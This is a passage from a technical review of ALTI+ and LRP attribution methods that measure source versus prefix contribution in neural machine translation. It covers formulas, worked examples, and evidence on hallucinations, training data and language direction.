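| (−1, 0) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector points away from the output and gets no share, although the output would have been (3, 1) without it. The vector-norm method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which compares only the vectors' lengths, would give the three tokens 60%, 17% and 23%. The third token affects the output without supporting it, so which method is better depends on which of the two is being measured.

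The formula also penalises vectors that overshoot the output. If one entry of the output is +2, a vector with +2 there scores 2 for that entry, one with +3 scores 1, and one with +4 scores 0. In an extreme case, every vector's total score is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. This happens with (5, 1) and (−3, 0), which add up to an output of (2, 1). It is unlikely with vectors of several hundred entries, but a program should have a rule for it.

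ALTI+ clips each token's contribution separately, so the source can get a share even if its vectors together oppose the output. Suppose that in the table (2.5, 0.5) is the residual connection and the other two vectors come from source tokens. The source then gets 1/3. But the two source vectors add up to (−0.5, 0.5), which is at a distance of 3 from the output, so the source would get nothing if it were scored as one vector. LRP's positive-only rule has a similar weakness.

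The formula divides by the tokens' total contribution, so the biases in $\epsilon$ are assigned none. ALTI+ therefore discards the biases in each block, whereas an LRP implementation may renormalise only at the end.

### Splitting a decoder layer

A decoder layer has two attention blocks. In the self-attention block, the formula above gives a share to each position in the prefix.

In the cross-attention block, the output is a sum of one vector for each encoder output $e_j$ and one for the residual connection, $\tilde y^s_t$:

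$$\tilde y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{J}L(F_t(e_j))+L(\tilde y^s_t)+\epsilon$$

The same formula turns these into $J+1$ shares. Write $r_t$ for the residual connection's share, so that the encoder outputs together get $1-r_t$.

The residual share $r_t$ covers the self-attention block's entire output. ALTI+ splits it across positions by multiplying each self-attention share by $r_t$. For example, if $r_t$ is 0.7 and the self-attention shares are 0.25 for an earlier position and 0.75 for the current one, the two positions get 0.175 and 0.525. With the encoder's 0.3, the row still sums to one.

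### Multiplying through the layers

Multiplying the encoder layers' share matrices, as in rollout, gives $C^{\text{enc}}=C^{L}\cdots C^{1}$. Row $j$ of the product contains each source token's share of the encoder output $e_j$. Because the encoder mixes tokens heavily, a share for the vector $e_j$ cannot be treated as a share for the source word $x_j$. Ferrando and colleagues found that the source token at the same position supplied 41% of an encoder output in their six-layer German-English model and just over 47% in M2M, a 12-layer model that translates between 100 languages.

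For decoder layer $l$, let $B^l$ be the matrix of shares that go to the encoder outputs and $A^l$ the matrix of shares that go to the decoder positions. Ferrando and colleagues then use the following procedure.

1. For every decoder layer, convert shares of encoder outputs into shares of source tokens: $S^l=B^l\,C^{\text{enc}}$.
2. Start with the first layer: $R^1=S^1$.
3. For each higher layer, add the source information that arrives through the decoder positions to what cross-attention newly brings in: $R^l=A^lR^{l-1}+S^l$.
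4. Multiply the decoder matrices to get the prefix tokens' shares: $P=A^L A^{L-1}\cdots A^1$.

The final matrix $R^L$ contains the source columns, and $P$ contains the prefix columns. The published algorithm describes a single step $t$, but $R^{l-1}$ needs a row for every position up to $t$ because self-attention uses all of them.

Take a decoder with two layers that is predicting the second word of a translation. The prefix consists of the start marker and the first word, so there is an earlier position and a current one. After layer one, the source share is 0.6 at the earlier position and 0.5 at the current position. In layer two, cross-attention gives the encoder 0.3 and the residual connection 0.7, and self-attention weighs the two positions 0.25 and 0.75. The source information that arrives through the decoder is

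$$0.25\times0.6+0.75\times0.5=0.525$$

and the source contribution is

$$0.3+0.7\times0.525=0.6675$$

The prefix contribution is the remaining 0.3325. Cross-attention in layer two supplied less than half of the source's 0.6675. The earlier position supplied 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.105, which shows that ALTI+, like LRP, attributes information to the source even when it arrives through an earlier target position.

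To divide the prefix contribution between its two tokens, suppose that layer one split the prefix's 0.5 at the current position into 0.2 for the start marker and 0.3 for the first word. At the earlier position, the prefix's 0.4 belongs entirely to the start marker, which is the only prefix token there. The start marker then gets 0.7 × (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.175, and the first word gets 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.1575.

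Mixing in the encoder cannot change the total. Suppose that cross-attention gives two encoder outputs 0.2 and 0.1, and that these outputs draw on the two source tokens in the proportions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The source tokens get 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, which again sum to 0.3. The same holds for any encoder, because every row of $C^{\text{enc}}$ sums to one. As with LRP, a program that computes only the source contribution can skip the encoder, and here it needs just one number per position:

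$$s^l_t=(1-r^l_t)+\sum_{k\le t}A^l_{tk}\,s^{l-1}_k,\qquad s^0_k=0$$

With this shortcut, ALTI+ would count whatever the decoder took from the encoder's output as source contribution, even if the encoder had failed and produced nearly the same vectors for every sentence.

Facebook Research's *ALTI+*, a version of the original code adapted to the multilingual model NLLB-200, includes an example with 12 source tokens and 9 predicted tokens. Its matrix has 9 rows, one per predicted token, and 21 columns, one for each of the 12 source tokens and 9 prefix tokens, counting the start marker. Most uses of the matrix average the source contribution over the rows, but the columns can also be used, for example, to look for source words that a translation left out.

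### Deeper models get higher source contributions

Every decoder layer gives the source another chance to enter. The size of this effect isn't in Ferrando and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their equations. Suppose that every cross-attention block gives its residual connection the same share $r$ at every position. Each row of $A^l$ then sums to $r$. The product of two such matrices has rows that sum to $r^2$, and the product of all $L$ has rows that sum to $r^L$. So

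$$\text{prefix contribution}=r^L,\qquad\text{source contribution}=1-r^L$$

| Residual share per layer | Source contribution, 6 layers | Source contribution, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

A 6-layer and a 12-layer model that take the same share from the source in each layer can thus have source contributions of 0.47 and 0.72. In real models the residual share varies between layers and positions, and each layer of a deeper model may change the vector less. A 12-layer model with a residual share of 0.949 would match the 6-layer model's 0.47. The total alone doesn't show whether two models differ because of their depth or because of how they use the source, so totals of 0.47 and 0.72 don't establish that the second model is more faithful to its input.

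Thresholds for average source contribution also don't carry over to a model with a different number of layers. Facebook Research comments in the example that the average should be about 0.5 or more, and a correct translation of the example sentence scores 0.47.

In this formula, a small change in the residual share can noticeably change the source contribution. With six layers, raising the residual share from 0.90 to 0.92 lowers the source contribution from 0.47 to 0.39. This drop is slightly larger than the gap in Facebook Research's example between the correct translation and a hallucinated one, which has a source contribution of 0.40. Small errors in measuring the residual share could have an equally large effect if they went in the same direction in every layer.

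Adding layers can also make the shares of individual tokens harder to distinguish. Biccari and colleagues use the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest L1 distance between any two rows, to measure how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are the same. An encoder layer with the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) has a coefficient of 0.3. Two such layers in sequence give (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and the coefficient falls to 0.09. When the coefficient is close to 0, every output seems to draw on the input tokens in the same proportions, so the matrix no longer shows which source word an output vector depends on.

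Biccari and colleagues observed this trend with depth in Transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. In the translation encoders that Ferrando and colleagues tested, the token at the same position still had shares of 41% and 47%, so the rows had not become identical. In any case, the blurring within the encoder does not affect the source contribution.

### Testing the shares against human word alignments

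Ferrando and colleagues tested the cross-attention shares on word alignment. Annotators had marked which German and English words correspond in 508 sentence pairs, and had labelled each link as sure or merely possible. For each English token, a method proposes the German token with the largest share. If $A$ is the set of proposed links, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible ones (which include the sure ones), the alignment error rate is

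$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

A score of zero is perfect. The shares come from the fifth of six decoder layers, because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer reflects word alignment best. The results are averages over five models trained from different random seeds. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already tested simpler methods on the same 508 pairs, and the table combines the two sets of results.

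| Method | Alignment error (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 |
| Vector norms, with layer normalisation and residual connection | 42.5 |
| Attention weights, ignoring the end-of-sentence token and final punctuation | 39.3 |
| ALTI+ cross-attention shares | 38.8 |
| GIZA++, a statistical word aligner | 21.0 |

ALTI+ has 8.9 points less error than attention weights and 2.6 points less than vector norms. But ignoring the final tokens removes 8.4 points, nearly as much as the whole ALTI+ calculation. Most of the improvement on this test therefore seems to come from giving no credit to tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing.

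An error of 38.8% is still high, but the comparison with GIZA++ puts every method that extracts alignments from a prediction at a disadvantage. GIZA++ uses both complete sentences, whereas a translation model at step $t$ has not yet received the word it is about to produce as input, and it may assign a higher probability to a word other than the one in the human translation. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead aligned the word that the decoder had just received, the error of vector norms fell from 41.4% to 25.0%. Human alignments are also an imperfect standard for explanations, since a model may legitimately use the prefix to predict a word that an annotator would link to a source word.

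More importantly, this test doesn't measure source contribution, because alignment depends only on which source token has the largest share. If every source share were halved and the residual connection got the difference, the alignment error would be the same. The test also uses a single layer, so it provides no evidence about multiplying contributions across layers.

In the encoder, the share that each token keeps at its own position from layer to layer closely follows an earlier curve obtained with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. This supports the multiplication step, at least in the encoder. For the balance between source and prefix, Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared the length of the vector that cross-attention adds with their noise-based measure of source influence. In the sentence about Mr Burtone, the two rose and fell together, and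 tokens such as "and" and "gentlemen" had short cross-attention vectors. The noise-based measure is independent, but they show this agreement for only one sentence.

### The end-of-sentence token as a way to skip the source

When predicting the next word requires no information from the source, a cross-attention head can put its weight on a token whose transformed vector is close to zero. The decoder's state then passes through the residual connection nearly unchanged. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's German-English models, this token is usually the source's end-of-sentence token, but in one of the five training runs it was the final punctuation mark. A program that masks only the end-of-sentence token may therefore mask the wrong token.

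Adpositions such as "of" and "by" had more than half of their attention on these final tokens 49% of the time, compared with 34% for particles, 12% for verbs and 7% for numerals. This is broadly the expected order, because the preceding words often determine an adposition but almost never determine a number. However, nouns had a rate of 24% and auxiliary verbs only 4.5%, so the pattern isn't a simple split between grammatical words and content words. The rate for nouns is perhaps higher because the later pieces of a split noun depend on its first piece.

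Ferrando and colleagues tested this account by using ALTI+ to measure the residual connection's share directly. They correlated this share with the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token and found a high correlation in almost every layer, with the highest in the last ones. They conclude that the model uses the final tokens to skip the source.

The correlation supports that conclusion less strongly than it may seem to, because once the token's transformed vector is near zero, moving attention to it must shrink what the source adds, and this alone will usually raise the residual share. The main finding is that the vector is near zero. Showing that the model depends on this mechanism would require an intervention, such as giving the token an ordinary vector and checking whether the translation gets worse.

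In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied attention sinks in image models. An attention sink is a token that draws a disproportionate amount of attention from many others. The study found two kinds of sink, which look the same in the attention weights. A "no-op" sink has a near-zero vector and lets a head do nothing. A "broadcast" sink has a vector of normal size and adds the same content to every token that attends to it. Replacing a no-op sink's vector with zeros barely changed the model's output vectors, but giving it an ordinary vector, or removing the attention to it, changed them considerably, as would be expected if the model needs the sink to add nothing.

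In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) found that the end-of-sentence token took 78% to 87% of all cross-attention when a version of NLLB-200 with 12 decoder layers translated from English into four African languages. Ordinary words and word pieces shared 9% to 17%. They interpret the token as a no-op, but they analyse only attention weights, which can't distinguish a no-op from a broadcast sink. Their interpretation is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues found near-zero vectors for the final tokens in both M2M and their German-English model.

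Mutisya and Mugane recommend deleting the attention to tokens such as the end-of-sentence token and rescaling the rest to sum to one. That makes sense for studying word alignment, but it discards information needed to measure source contribution. Suppose that a head puts 90% of its attention on the end-of-sentence token and 10% on a source word at one step, and the reverse at another. After rescaling, the source word has 100% in both cases.

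### What ALTI+ leaves out

ALTI+ doesn't analyse the feed-forward network that follows the attention blocks in every layer. This network processes each position separately, so it can't carry information from one token to another, but it can strengthen or erase information already there. If it erased everything that cross-attention had just added, the source contribution computed by ALTI+ would stay the same. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) addresses this gap with Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole encoder layer. It sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change after the feed-forward network. Value Zeroing outperformed attention-based scores in tests on encoders, but it doesn't by itself divide contributions between source and prefix in a translation model.

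Multiplying contributions through the layers also relies on the simplifying assumption that each block uses source and prefix information in the same proportions as its input vectors contain them. Suppose that after layer one a vector is (1, 1), with the first entry entirely from the source and the second entirely from the prefix. If a head in layer two uses only the second entry, ALTI+ still attributes half of what the head uses to the source, although the true share is zero. LRP tracks individual neurons, so it would attribute everything the head uses to the prefix.

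A share also does not measure how much information is retained. Ferrando and colleagues describe a study by Brunner and colleagues of an encoder-only model, in which an input token contributed only about 10% to its own last-layer vector. The token's identity could still be recovered from that vector 93% of the time. Similarly, a source with a small contribution may still determine which word the model chooses.

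ALTI+ measures contributions to the decoder's last vector and leaves out the output softmax, so it does not explain the score of any particular word. In forced decoding, the row for step $t$ depends on the source and the tokens before $t$, but not on the token at $t$. A correct word and a hallucinated one after the same prefix have the same source contribution, and the choice between them affects only later rows.

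### ALTI+ compared with LRP

| | LRP, as in Voita and colleagues | ALTI+ |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The highest logit, or another chosen logit | The decoder's last vector |
| Computation for all tokens | One forward pass and a backward pass per token | One forward pass and small matrix products |
| Feed-forward networks | Included | Left out |
| Attention weights | Receive relevance, which passes on to queries and keys | Taken as given |
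| Opposing evidence | Dropped neuron by neuron | Netted within each token's vector, then clipped at zero |
| First predicted token | Source contribution set to 1 | Calculated like any other |
| Start marker | Outside both source and prefix | Part of the prefix |

ALTI+ takes much less computation than LRP to produce token-level scores. For a 20-token source and a 25-token translation, LRP takes the equivalent of about 50 forward passes, while ALTI+ takes one forward pass plus the computation of the transformed vectors. In the standard base model, which has 8 heads and 512-dimensional vectors, combining the heads for all 500 pairs of source and target tokens takes about 2 million multiplications per cross-attention block, compared with about 50 million for the feed-forward network of one decoder layer on the same 25 tokens. The difference between the methods is smaller when only a sentence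 average is needed, because LRP can compute it in a single backward pass.

ALTI+ is less convenient for long texts because the number of transformed vectors grows with the product of the source and translation lengths. If each is 1,000 tokens long, a single cross-attention block has a million vectors, which take up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. A program can avoid storing them all at once by processing a few rows at a time.

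LRP is the better choice for questions about a specific word, since it can start from that word's logit. Voita and colleagues reported LRP averages over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length, whereas Ferrando and colleagues designed ALTI+ to explain single predictions. However, either method can produce scores for one sentence or averages over many.

LRP and ALTI+ give different results for the end-of-sentence token. Using LRP, Voita and colleagues found that it contributed more to the translation than any other source token, and suggested that the model uses it to track the distance to the end of the sentence or to recognise the tone. In ALTI+'s cross-attention shares, it contributes almost nothing. This may be partly because LRP counts a token's effect on where the attention goes, while ALTI+ counts only what the token adds. Voita and colleagues also measured the contribution of the input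 token, whose information the encoder may have spread to other positions, whereas the near-zero share belongs to the encoder's output at the final position. The models also translated different language pairs, one English into French and the other German into English.

Sentence scores depend on how the start marker is treated. Voita and colleagues set the source contribution to 1 at the first step, but in ALTI+ the start marker keeps the share carried by the residual connections. With six layers and a residual share of 0.9 in each, the start marker keeps 0.53, so the first word's source contribution is 0.47. The start marker also takes a share at every later step. In the two-layer example its share was 0.175, and removing it and renormalising would raise the source contribution from 0.67 to 0.81. A multilingual model may also have a language tag in the prefix, which can likewise be counted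 or removed. A comparison of ALTI+ and LRP scores should treat these tokens the same way in both methods, and even then it should compare how the methods rank sentences, not the values.

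## What source contribution looks like in ordinary and forced decoding

Whether a source contribution is low depends on what is normal for the same model, at the same point in the sentence and after the same kind of prefix. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments by Voita and colleagues, who adapted LRP to translation for the purpose.

The models are standard base Transformers, each trained on a random subset of 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 or 30 million sentence pairs from the English-French data of WMT14, a 2014 translation competition. Every measurement is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs that share the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. If the lengths varied, an average at step 20 would mix the last words of some sentences with the middle of others. The patterns were the same for sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens. Except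 where the amount of training data varies, the results below come from the model trained on 1 million pairs.

Their curves show how source contribution changes between conditions, but don't give a typical percentage. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports that source contribution, measured with ALTI+, settled at about 65% in one English-German text model.

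### Position in the sentence

Source contribution falls as the translation gets longer, and it drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues expected the gradual fall because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and contains more text that the next word has to agree with. The sharp drop suggests that the model relies mainly on the target prefix to determine when to stop.

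Some of the gradual fall may occur simply because the prefix gets longer. Suppose every input token always received an equal share. With 20 source tokens, the source's total share would be 20/21, or 95%, at the second step and 20/42, or 48%, at the 23rd. So a declining curve doesn't by itself show that a model is giving source tokens less weight than prefix tokens.

*Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found the same decline with a version of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's noise test. If $C_S$ is the variance of the next word's probability under noise in the source, and $C_T$ the variance under noise in the prefix, then the source's share, which the study calls source influence, is

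$$\frac{C_S}{C_S+C_T}$$

Two such different methods agree, so it is unlikely that LRP's rules created the decline. Their agreement doesn't rule out the counting effect, because a longer prefix also contains a larger number of noisy vectors.

Voita and colleagues also added up each source token's contribution to the whole translation, after rescaling the source contributions at every step to sum to one. The last three source tokens (the final word, the punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token) contributed the most. Among the others, early tokens contributed more than late ones, perhaps because English and French have similar word order. Someone looking for untranslated source words in the columns of a contribution matrix can therefore expect somewhat smaller totals later in the sentence.

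### The entropy of contributions

Two predictions can have the same source contribution even though one depends on a single source word and the other on the whole sentence. Entropy measures this difference. Divide each source token's contribution by the source contribution to get shares $p_i$ that sum to one. Then

$$H_t=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{R_t(x_i)}{R_t(\text{source})}$$

With four source tokens and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. With four equal shares it is 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 2.6 in the first case and 4 in the second. Both measures are the same whether the source as a whole supplies 80% of the prediction or 20%.

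The entropy of source contributions rose over about the first two thirds of the translation and then fell. It was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, so ending the translation seems to depend on much of the source sentence. Voita and colleagues describe low entropy as confidence in the choice of source tokens, which differs from confidence in the predicted word, as measured by Seq-Logprob.

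The entropy of the prefix contributions, computed with the same formula, was higher for longer prefixes, and Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actually uses long contexts. But the maximum possible entropy also rises with prefix length, from 0.69 with two tokens to 3.09 with 22. Dividing the entropy by this maximum would test their conclusion better.

### Human and model-written prefixes

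Source contribution was higher and had lower entropy when the prefix came from the model's own translation than when it came from a human one. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are easier to continue. Translations produced by beam search have fewer rare words, simpler syntax and less reordering than human translations.

Under forced decoding, a good human translation tends to have a lower source contribution score than a good machine translation of the same sentence, so a threshold set on machine output will flag too many human translations. Comparing a model's hallucinations with human references, rather than with the model's good translations, will make the difference in scores look smaller because the references' scores are also lower.

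Forced decoding of references can also hide a failure. In *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation*, a German-English system with little training data scored 29.4 BLEU on text like its training data and 4.5 on IT text. (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.) Yet the average source influence was almost the same, at 67.1% and 66.2%. The measurement used the reference translations instead of the system's own, so every prediction followed a correct prefix and the average couldn't show what happens after the model makes a mistake.

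### More training data

In Voita and colleagues' experiment, models trained on more data generally had higher source contribution and lower entropy, both for reference translations and for their own. The models also differed in training length and batch size. The researchers trained each one until it converged, which took about 57,000 batches for the smallest dataset and 600,000 batches, each twice as large, for the datasets of 5 million pairs or more.

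Other studies don't always find the same effect. *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* includes systems trained on a small corpus and on one about 30 times as large, with results for the same three kinds of unfamiliar text:

| Text and direction | Source influence, small → large corpus (%) | BLEU, small → large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| IT, German to English | 66.2 → 75.4 | 4.5 → 20.8 |
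| Law, German to English | 58.7 → 71.2 | 7.6 → 32.0 |
| Medical, German to English | 62.6 → 65.8 | 10.0 → 23.3 |
| IT, English to German | 62.4 → 61.3 | 6.9 → 10.6 |
| Law, English to German | 58.8 → 58.1 | 7.7 → 28.3 |
| Medical, English to German | 62.0 → 59.9 | 11.0 → 17.4 |

More data raised source influence only for translation into English. English-German translation of legal text improved by more than 20 BLEU points with no measured rise in source influence. The source influence scores are averages over three training runs. For the large English-German systems, the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 6 points, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

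Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, used LRP and found high source contribution in models trained with less data, the reverse of Voita and colleagues' result. Their models started from pretrained language models, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Their English-French model reached 31 BLEU with only 22,000 sentence pairs, compared with 42 for 23 million, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to how much such a model has learned. The effect of data also seems to depend on the language, since their English-Gujarati models had higher source contribution with parallel data than without it.

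### Stages of training

During training, source contribution first falls, then rises quickly, and then hardly changes. Voita and colleagues found this with English-French, where the contributions were close to their final values after about 20,000 batches. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) repeated the measurement for English-Russian and English-German and examined the models' output at each stage.

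In the first stage, the models learned to imitate the target language. For the first 500 steps, the English-Russian model used only the ten most frequent tokens. It then produced frequent phrases that were still unrelated to the source. In the second stage, translation quality rose quickly and the output became nearly word-by-word translation. The last stage mostly affected word order. In the second half of training, BLEU rose by only 0.4, while the translations moved further from the word order of the source. Source contribution barely reflected this improvement.

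The first stage of training supports the low-source-contribution hypothesis without using altered prefixes, because the models produced unrelated phrases while source contribution was falling. But source contribution was higher at the very start of training, when the weights were nearly random and the output was useless, so a model can have high source contribution without translating.

Alastruey and colleagues reproduced the three stages with ALTI+ but explain the first one differently. They compared text translation with speech translation. A speech system trained from scratch went through all three stages but took about 30,000 updates to reach a stable source contribution, compared with about 6,000 for text. A speech system whose encoder had already learned speech recognition skipped the first stage. They conclude that a model relies on the prefix early in training because its encoder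 does not yet produce anything useful, not because it has to learn the target language first.

The speech system trained from scratch never reached the source contribution of the one with the pretrained encoder. Alastruey and colleagues therefore changed its cross-attention blocks to scale the cross-attention output and the residual connection to the same length, then sum them with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. English-German quality rose from 20.4 to 22.2 BLEU, almost matching the pretrained system's 22.4. This is good evidence that the weak flow of source information had limited the model's translation quality.

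This result isn't evidence that 65% is the best source contribution. The researchers chose a weight of 0.65 to match the total they had measured, but the weight applies in every layer. If ALTI+ gave the residual connection 0.35 in each of six layers, the total source contribution would be $1-0.35^6$, or 99.8%. Equal weights with the same scaling also helped, giving 21.6 BLEU.

### Random prefixes

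To see what happens when a translation goes wrong, Voita and colleagues gave the model prefixes from human translations of other sentences, which were fluent French but unrelated to the source. Source contribution was much lower at every step than with the right prefix, even when the random prefix was a single token. The entropy of source contributions was high and roughly constant, so the model may not have identified which source words were relevant.

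Earlier research had found that language models can recover from a distorted beginning. Voita and colleagues saw no such recovery and concluded that the translation model tends to fall into a "hallucination mode". However, they measured only what contributed to the next word. They inferred hallucination from the low source contribution and did not check whether the model's own continuations would have been unrelated to the source.

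### Training methods that reduce exposure bias

Voita and colleagues also used the random prefixes to test Wang and Sennrich's account of exposure bias. If exposure bias makes a model rely too heavily on its prefix, a training method that removes the bias should raise source contribution.

The method Wang and Sennrich had used is minimum risk training. The model first trains in the usual way. It then writes several candidate translations $\tilde y$ of each source sentence, and further training reduces their expected loss:

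$$\text{risk}=\sum_{\tilde y}\tilde P(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

The loss $\Delta$ measures how much a candidate differs from the human translation $y$, using a sentence-level version of BLEU. $\tilde P$ is the model's probability for the candidate, smoothed and rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and losses 0.8 and 0.3. The risk is 0.60, and it falls to 0.50 if training swaps the probabilities. Because the model generates the candidates itself, it is trained on prefixes like those it will produce when translating.

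Voita and colleagues compared this with word dropout, which replaces 10% of the words in the training data with random ones. Only target-side dropout exposes the model to faulty prefixes, so the source-side version was a useful comparison.

| Change in training | Source contribution, model-written prefix | Source contribution, random prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher | Highest of all the models |
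| Word dropout on the target side | Higher | Higher |
| Word dropout on the source side | No clear change | Lower |

Minimum risk training also lowered the entropy of source contributions, while both kinds of dropout raised it for model-generated prefixes. Voita and colleagues conclude that exposure bias makes models rely too much on the prefix.

The result for minimum risk training fits that conclusion well. The dropout results are weaker evidence about exposure bias, because they have a simpler explanation. Random words in either the source or the prefix make that input less reliable during training, so the model learns to rely on it less.

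No one measured exposure bias, source contribution and hallucination in the same model. Wang and Sennrich found that minimum risk training made hallucinations rarer in German-English systems. Voita and colleagues measured source contribution in English-French systems, and trained with 50 sampled candidates per sentence where Wang and Sennrich used 4. Hallucinations plausibly became rarer because the model used the source more, but these experiments don't establish that.

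Source influence and translation quality can also change independently. *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* compared several ways of altering the training data, including the following for German to English:

| Change to the training data | Source influence (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 29.4 |
| Random words on the source side | 63.1 | 30.4 |
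| Random words on the target side | 70.3 | 30.4 |
| Extra examples with the translation in reverse order | 75.1 | 30.3 |
| Extra examples with aligned word pairs replaced at random | 67.1 | 31.5 |

Random words on the source side lowered source influence and random words on the target side raised it, in line with Voita and colleagues' dropout experiment, but both improved translation by the same amount. The largest improvement in the table came with no change in source influence. Reversed translations had the highest source influence, so choosing among these training methods by that measure would have missed the one that improved translation most.

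### An added unknown-word token

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that they induced in their German-English model with a single token. They added the token for unknown words, usually written "unk", to the target prefix and let the model continue. They identified hallucinations with an existing procedure that uses two BLEU thresholds. The ordinary translation had to score at least 20, which showed that the model could translate the sentence. The translation with the added token had to score no more than 3, which meant that it had almost nothing in common with the reference.

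In the cases that met both conditions, source contribution was much lower with the added token than without it. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignores the source during hallucinations. Their test is better than the random-prefix experiment in that it checks what the model then generated.

### Why these tests partly build in their result

In the random-prefix experiment, the source often can't determine the next word. If the source is about fishing quotas and the prefix is "The train to Paris leaves at", nothing in the source completes the sentence, so a fluent continuation has to come from the prefix. Even a model that normally uses the source well would have a low source contribution here. The experiment shows that the model tends to continue the prefix rather than start again with the right content, but it can't show that this tendency causes hallucinations when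 nobody has supplied an unrelated prefix.

The unk test selects only cases in which the prefix had an enormous effect on the output. Each case compares two translations of the same source by the same model, and the only difference is one token in the prefix. The thresholds keep the case only if that token turned an acceptable translation into one with almost no overlap with the reference. A method meant to measure the prefix's influence should give the prefix a large share in those sentences. The test is therefore a reasonable check that ALTI+ works, but weak evidence about hallucinations that arise on their own.

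A better comparison would include sentences that the model still translated correctly after the token was added. If source contribution fell just as much in those, the drop would be caused by the unusual prefix. If it fell only in the hallucinations, the drop would be associated with hallucination.

There is also some evidence that natural hallucinations differ from induced ones. With random prefixes, source contributions were spread widely over the source sentence. In the natural hallucinations that Onyshchuk and colleagues studied, cross-attention was more concentrated than in correct translations (0.296 compared with 0.249 on their scale) and moved less from one step to the next. The two results may be compatible, because attention can settle on an end-of-sentence token that contributes almost nothing. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that induced and natural hallucinations have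 the same internal pattern.

Other ways of inducing failure have the same general problem, because the choice of disturbance can determine which way the score moves. Weakening cross-attention directly reduces the source's share, and a test that disturbed the source instead of the prefix produced the opposite result to the unk test.

### Translation into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI+ to the multilingual model M2M, using sentences professionally translated into 101 languages. Source contribution was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Zulu and Xhosa each had fewer than 1 million sentence pairs available for training, whereas French and Spanish had more than 100 million. Source contribution was not as low when the model translated from Zulu or Xhosa into English.

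They hypothesize that a prefix in a language the model handles poorly disturbs it as the added unk token does, so that it stops following the source and behaves much as it does in a hallucination. An English prefix makes this less likely. They add that the hypothesis needs further research.

The caution is justified, because at least two other explanations could account for some of the difference, and one of them is grammar. *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* suggests that heavily inflected languages such as German and Romanian need more information from the prefix to get word endings right. Its Romanian results fit this, since source influence is 72.0% when translating from English into Romanian and 84.3% in the other direction. Zulu and Xhosa have long words built from many parts that must agree with each other, so a model may need the prefix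 more even when it translates well.

The other explanation is that a vocabulary that splits long words into many tokens produces longer translations, and source contribution falls as the translation gets longer. If all input tokens again received equal shares, a source of 25 tokens would have an average contribution of 0.68 for a 25-token translation and 0.59 for a 40-token one. This calculation counts the start marker as part of the prefix, as ALTI+ does.

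Translating into a language with little training data doesn't always lower source contribution either. In the same noise tests, source influence was 72.9% from German into Romansh, one such language, and 63.8% in the other direction. Those systems were trained only on German-Romansh pairs, so they had equally little data for both languages, whereas M2M was trained on far more English than Zulu. Ferrando and colleagues' explanation could still be right for M2M, but low source contribution alone can't establish that its Zulu translations resemble hallucinations. That would require checking the translations and finding that those with lower scores were more often detached from the source.

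### What to match before comparing two scores

Two source contributions are comparable only if they come from the same attribution method and the conditions below also match.

- **Model.** Use the same trained model, including the same checkpoint. Another training run of the same design can differ by several points.
- **Language direction.** Set a separate baseline for each direction. The two directions of one language pair can differ by more than 10 points.
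- **Position.** Compare individual tokens with tokens at a similar point in the sentence, and treat the end-of-sentence token separately.
- **Length.** Compare sentence averages only between sentences with similar numbers of source and target tokens.
- **Kind of prefix.** Don't mix human translations with the model's own. Keep the beam size fixed as well. In one of Wang and Sennrich's systems, the hallucination rate on unfamiliar domains rose from 27% with a beam of 1 to 39% with a beam of 50.

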